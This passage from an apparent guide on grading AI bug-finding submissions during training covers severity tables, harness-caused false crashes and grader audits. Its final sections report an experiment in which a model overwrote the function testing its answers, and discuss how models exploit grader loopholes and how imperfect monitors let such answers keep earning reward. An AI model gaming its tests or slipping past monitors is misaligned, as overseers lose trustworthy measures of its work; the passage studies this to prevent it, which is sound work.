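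The confirming tests need to be very accurate because real vulnerabilities are rare. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose 2% of reports describe a real vulnerability, and a test accepts 90% of those but also 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 reports, it accepts 18 real vulnerabilities and 49 others, so only 27% of the accepted reports are real. If it accepted 0.1% of the rest, the figure would be 95%. Dolan-Gavitt recommends asking the model for evidence and checking it with ordinary code.

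The number of repeats in step 7 depends on which bugs the team wants to keep. If a thread-timing bug crashes the program in one run out of ten, a team that uses five repeats will miss it 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.59), while a team that uses 44 will miss it less than 1% of the time. A team could run most submissions five times and use 44 repeats only for memory errors that don't recur.

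### The decision table

The table gives a starting point for open-ended discovery. "Review" means that the submission earns nothing automatically and goes to an expert.

| Report class | Default | Exception | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASan: out-of-bounds access, use-after-free, double free | Full | None if only debug code makes the access | An attacker may control memory or read secrets |
| UBSan: array index out of bounds | Full | None if the release build never makes the access | ASan can miss the same error |
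| UBSan: all other warnings | None | Full if the replay finds a memory error | Most wrong numbers do no damage |
| Failed debug assertion | None | Full if the replay finds a memory error; review for engines like V8 | Many of these assertions are harmless |
| Release assertion, panic or deliberate abort | None | Partial if an outsider can stop a service that others use | The check usually stops the program safely |
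| Abort by the allocator or stack protector | Review | Full if an ASan rerun finds the faulty write | Memory corruption often comes first |
| Null-pointer access near address zero | None | Partial if an outsider can stop a service that others use | It rarely gives control of memory |
| Memory leak | None | Partial if memory keeps growing on the real server | A single leak ends with the process |
| MSan: uninitialised value | None | Full if Valgrind confirms it and the value reaches an attacker or controls a memory access | Uninstrumented code causes false reports |
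| Timeout or memory exhaustion | None | Partial if a small input ties up a shared service | These are easy to find and can hide deeper bugs |
| Anything else | Review | None if the build turns out to be faulty | Unfamiliar output may mean a broken build |

Partial rewards need care because the break-even weight changes during training, and some training methods cancel the discount. A team that can't control for both should give each exception either the full reward or none.

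### Adapting the rule to the target

The attacker and the harm differ between targets, and so do some of the rewards.

| | Browser engine | Network server | File-parsing library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Author of a web page | Anyone who can connect | Anyone who supplies a file |
| Debug assertion with a clean replay | Review | None | None |
| Crash without memory corruption | None | Partial or full if other users lose the service | None, unless the task names a shared service |
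| Growing leak | None | Partial | None, unless the task names a shared service |
| Uninitialised memory in the output | Full if a script can read it | Full if a reply contains it | Full if the output goes to someone other than the file's owner |

The library is the hardest target to write a rule for, because the same code may run in a command-line tool and in a web service that converts images uploaded by strangers. The task should therefore name one application that uses the library, even if the model tests only the library.

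In target reproduction, the team can apply the decision table once, to the answer keys, before training starts. If a task's recorded report is a seven-byte leak, or an MSan report that Valgrind doesn't confirm, the team should drop the task. During training, the grader only has to check that the submission triggers the recorded bug. It doesn't need to judge severity or look for duplicates, but it should save any other memory error for review.

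In open-ended discovery, the grader has to apply the whole procedure to every submission. Removing duplicates then makes a large difference to the count. In *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026), for example, 14 genuine crashes came from only three bugs.

### When the model writes the harness

Step 6 is fairly easy if the team supplies one well-tested harness. It becomes much harder if the model writes its own, because a library can crash when its caller breaks the library's rules. This harness for the toy parser contains such a mistake:

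```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    parse(data, 5);      /* claims 5 bytes, whatever the size */
    return 0;
}
```

If the input file contains only the letter `N`, the parser reads four bytes past the end of a one-byte buffer. ASan reports `heap-buffer-overflow` in `parse`, the same error type and function as for the parser's real overflow. But this overflow isn't a bug in the parser, because a C function can't check whether the length it receives is correct. The plain harness passes the real length, so with that harness the program exits normally on the same file.

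Crashes of this kind can far outnumber real bugs. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on up to 20 C and C++ libraries, with language models writing the harnesses in each system. Each system filtered its own crashes, and the researchers then judged the remaining candidates by hand. The false-positive rate below is the share of those candidates that were not library bugs.

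| System | How it filters crashes | Candidates | Real bugs | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzAgent | Compares values from the running program with the library's rules | 128 | 102 | 20.31% |
| PromptFuzz | Tests each new harness briefly and drops those that fail | 89 | 5 | 94.38% |
| ProteusFuzz | Extends PromeFuzz | 439 | 4 | 99.09% |
| PromeFuzz | Asks a language model to judge the stack trace and summaries of the library's functions | 316 | 1 | 99.68% |

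A crash in the video library libaom shows why a stack trace isn't enough. The harness always allocated memory for an image format with small colour planes, but sometimes labelled the image as a format with full-size planes. The encoder then read past the end of the buffer, several calls deep inside the library. PromeFuzz wrongly classified this as a library bug because its summary of the encoding function didn't include the rule about plane sizes. FuzzAgent stops the program in a debugger, reads the actual format and buffer sizes, and looks for the rule that connects them. Lyu and colleagues attribute 75.8% of PromeFuzz's false positives to missing information about values like these.

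The researchers found 20 of FuzzAgent's 26 false positives by trying to reproduce them, and dropped the other six after hearing from maintainers. One of those six was an out-of-memory report in the video library libvpx, which the maintainers closed because the format allows images of 65,536 by 65,536 pixels. Maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of the 102 remaining bugs, which is good independent evidence for FuzzAgent's figure. The other three rates depend more on the judgement of FuzzAgent's developers, although the gap is too large for a few disputed cases to explain.

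HarnessAgent, Yang and colleagues' system, reported 43 false crashes and found 15 real bugs in 11 libraries, a false-positive rate of 74%. Developers had fixed 11 of the 15. The paper doesn't describe how the team judged the 43 false crashes, though it mentions manual triage in a separate test. It groups the false crashes into three types: calling a function before the library is in the right state, freeing memory wrongly or not at all, and passing invalid arguments. Only eight of the real bugs were heap overflows, and most of the others were infinite loops, which would earn a partial reward or nothing under the decision table.

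**A language model's verdict on whether a crash is reachable is too unreliable to use as the reward.** In *FalseCrashReducer*, Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen, which writes harnesses for individual functions, including internal ones. Its agents marked 70% of 4,835 crashes as false. The team added an agent that reads a function's callers to decide whether the program could trigger the crash. In one case, the agent rejected an overflow on a one-byte buffer because the program checks the buffer's size before calling the function. But the researchers found only ten of the 20 analyses they reviewed reliable, and the agent reached the same conclusion in three repeated runs for only 68% of 200 crashes.

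A better test requires a working input. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, define a fair crash as one that some harness could trigger at the same line by using only the library's public functions, and using them correctly. No program can decide this in every case, but a grader can approximate it in two stages:

1. Run the input in a program that ships with the library, such as its command-line tool. Give the reward if the same fault occurs at the same place.
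2. If the tool can't reach that code, have a separate model write a second harness from the public documentation alone. Send the finding to review if this harness triggers the same fault, and give no reward if it doesn't.

The first stage would be too strict on its own. Only seven of the 21 bugs Lyu and colleagues found in libaom were directly reachable through its command-line tools.

Human-written harnesses need checking too. Sheng and colleagues used their system to audit 586 harnesses that OSS-Fuzz runs in production and found 53 faults, of which maintainers confirmed 45. Fourteen of the 53 had caused false crashes. Faulty harnesses can also hide bugs. Correcting the order of calls in an OpenSSL harness exposed an out-of-bounds read that had gone unnoticed for more than 25 years.

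According to *MASFuzzer* (2026), the line between misuse and a bug is often blurred because C libraries seldom check their arguments. The paper classifies 27 of its 43 distinct crashes as misuse, and 17 of those involved clear violations of the library's documentation. *CKGFuzzer* (2024) treats unclear cases as misuse, a category that accounted for 168 of its 199 crashes. Treating them as misuse is the safer default for a training reward, since accepting bad answers seems to do more damage than rejecting good ones.

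### One hundred submissions

Suppose a model audits an image library that a web service runs on strangers' uploads, in a process that many users share. The model submits 100 PoCs, some with a harness it wrote itself. A full reward is 1 and a partial reward is 0.25. These figures are invented.

| Report class | Submitted | Pass the confirming test | Not a harness fault | Stable | New bugs | Reward |
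|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASan memory error | 14 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Failed debug assertion | 30 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Deliberate abort | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Leak | 16 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| UBSan arithmetic warning | 14 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MSan report | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No failure | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **30** | **24** | **23** | **10** | **8.5** |

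A naive oracle scores this batch at 90, while the counting rule scores it at 8.5. The confirming tests remove the most submissions. For example, 26 of the 30 assertion failures disappear in the replay. The other four lead to two memory errors, one of which the grader has already counted among the ASan reports.

The rule also makes mistakes. Suppose an expert later examines every submission and finds that one of the ten rewarded bugs is really a harness fault, because the harness broke an undocumented rule about buffer sizes. The expert also finds three real vulnerabilities that earned nothing:

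- A use-after-free depended on thread timing and didn't recur in five repeats.
- A debug assertion guarded an array, but ASan missed the out-of-bounds read in the replay.
- An arithmetic overflow affected an allocation size, but the submitted value happened to do no damage.

The batch therefore contained 12 real vulnerabilities, and the rule rewarded nine of them. The naive oracle rewarded all 12, but it gave most of its reward to submissions that demonstrated no vulnerability. Of the three bugs the rule missed, more repeats might have caught the first, and a second try with a different input might have caught the other two.

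### Checks during training

The team should track each report class's share of submissions, which shows what the model is looking for, and its share of the reward, which shows what training reinforces. In the invented batch, assertion failures make up 30% of submissions but only 12% of the reward. If their share of submissions keeps rising anyway, the model may have found a kind of assertion failure that the grader wrongly accepts.

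To tell whether the model is getting better at the intended task, which reward shares can't show, the team needs a fixed set of programs that it never uses for training, each with known memory errors. It can test the model on them every 50 steps or so and count only confirmed memory errors. If the model solves 30% of 200 tasks, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/200), or about 3 percentage points, so a fall to 27% could easily be chance.

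Experts should also check random samples by hand. If the grader's true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

With no errors in 30 checks, the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5%. That limit falls to 3% with no errors in 100 checks and about 1% with none in 300, but a single error in 300 raises it to about 1.6%. *CKGFuzzer* checked a tenth of the crashes its system had rejected, or about 17, and agreed with every rejection. By the same calculation, up to 16% of the rejections could still have been wrong.

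The grader's error rate on low-value reports needs to stay below the break-even weight. If the grader wrongly gives a full reward to a fraction *e* of these reports, they earn *e* on average, the same as if the team had given each one a partial reward of *e*. At the earlier break-even weight of 1/12, wrongly accepting more than about 8% of low-value reports would draw the model towards them. On the well-tested target the limit was 1/120, and it would take about 360 checks without an error to show that the grader was below it.

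Rejected reports need their own sample. In the invented batch, the grader rejected 67 failures for reasons other than duplication, and three of them were real vulnerabilities. An expert who checked 20 of the 67 at random would have a 34% chance of finding none of the three. The team should also sample each report class separately, because the overall error rate can be low even when most decisions in one class are wrong. It should take new samples throughout training, since the team can learn little from an audit at step 100 about what the model submits at step 1,000.

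Language models can help with these audits if they have access to the code. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), an agent identified 95.5% of the false alarms in a set of warnings about OSS-Fuzz projects, while the same model with a plain prompt identified 36.4%. The agent did better mostly because it could follow code across files. The warnings came from tools that analyse source code without running it, so accuracy may differ for crashes.

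Several changes should prompt a closer look:

- The reward rises while the score on the held-out programs stays flat or falls.
- One function or outside library accounts for a growing share of the rewards. If the library is zlib and the reports come from MSan, the build is probably at fault.
- Almost every attempt on one target succeeds.
- Successful attempts become much shorter, or start with a search of the source code for `assert`.
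- Valid files begin to produce reports after a compiler or library update.
- More and more reports end up in the "other" class.

The team should then stop training on the affected targets, correct the rule and rescore the saved submissions. If the model has learned a bad habit, going back to an earlier checkpoint may be quicker than training the habit away.

### Zero reward, a penalty or screening

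A team can treat a rejected report in three ways. It can give the attempt zero reward, the same as for finding nothing. It can subtract a penalty, so the attempt scores worse than finding nothing. Or it can screen the attempt out of the training update.

Experiments on programming problems offer some evidence about penalties and screening. Researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model in an environment where a loophole let it replace the function that tested its answers. With no countermeasure, the model used the loophole in 79% of its final answers. The researchers then added a monitor to detect these answers, and either penalised them or screened them out. When the monitor was always right, the rate fell to about zero with penalties and 0.9% with screening. With less accurate monitors, penalties still prevented the behaviour more reliably, but screening harmed the model's coding ability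 less, by about 2.3 percentage points at the same monitor accuracy.

Those penalties were closer to what a bug-finding team would call zero reward. They cancelled the 3 points an answer had gained through the loophole, leaving it with the 0.5 points that a wrong answer in the correct format also received. So the results support zero reward over screening, but they don't show whether a negative score would work better.

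Zero reward can fail when the monitor misses some of the loophole answers. In one run, it missed about 10% of them, and those earned 3.5 points each. The rest earned 0.5, the same as an honest wrong answer. The loophole therefore averaged 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, so training continued to favour it. The researchers calculated that a 4-point penalty would have lowered the average to −0.1, but they expected a penalty that large to do more damage whenever the monitor was wrong.

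Penalizing harmless assertion failures, rather than giving them zero reward, can also teach a bug finder to give up. Suppose that four of 16 attempts submit a harmless assertion failure and the other 12 submit nothing. With zero reward, all 16 score the same and the model learns nothing from the group. If each assertion failure scores −1 instead, the average is −0.25, so those four attempts get an advantage of −0.75 and the 12 that submitted nothing get +0.25. The penalty also discourages near misses more strongly than a zero would. Unlike replacing the test function, submitting an assertion failure isn't cheating, so there is less reason to punish it.

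For these reasons, a reward of zero is the better default for genuine low-value reports. A small penalty makes more sense for claims that the grader can't reproduce, particularly in audits where the model can submit any number of PoCs.

Screening suits reports whose value is still unknown, such as a failed V8 assertion awaiting expert review. A zero would teach the model that the finding was worthless, and a full reward would teach it that any such assertion is enough. The team should limit how many attempts it screens out, because in one of the coding experiments the monitor removed more than half of the attempts, and the loophole answers it missed then dominated the updates.
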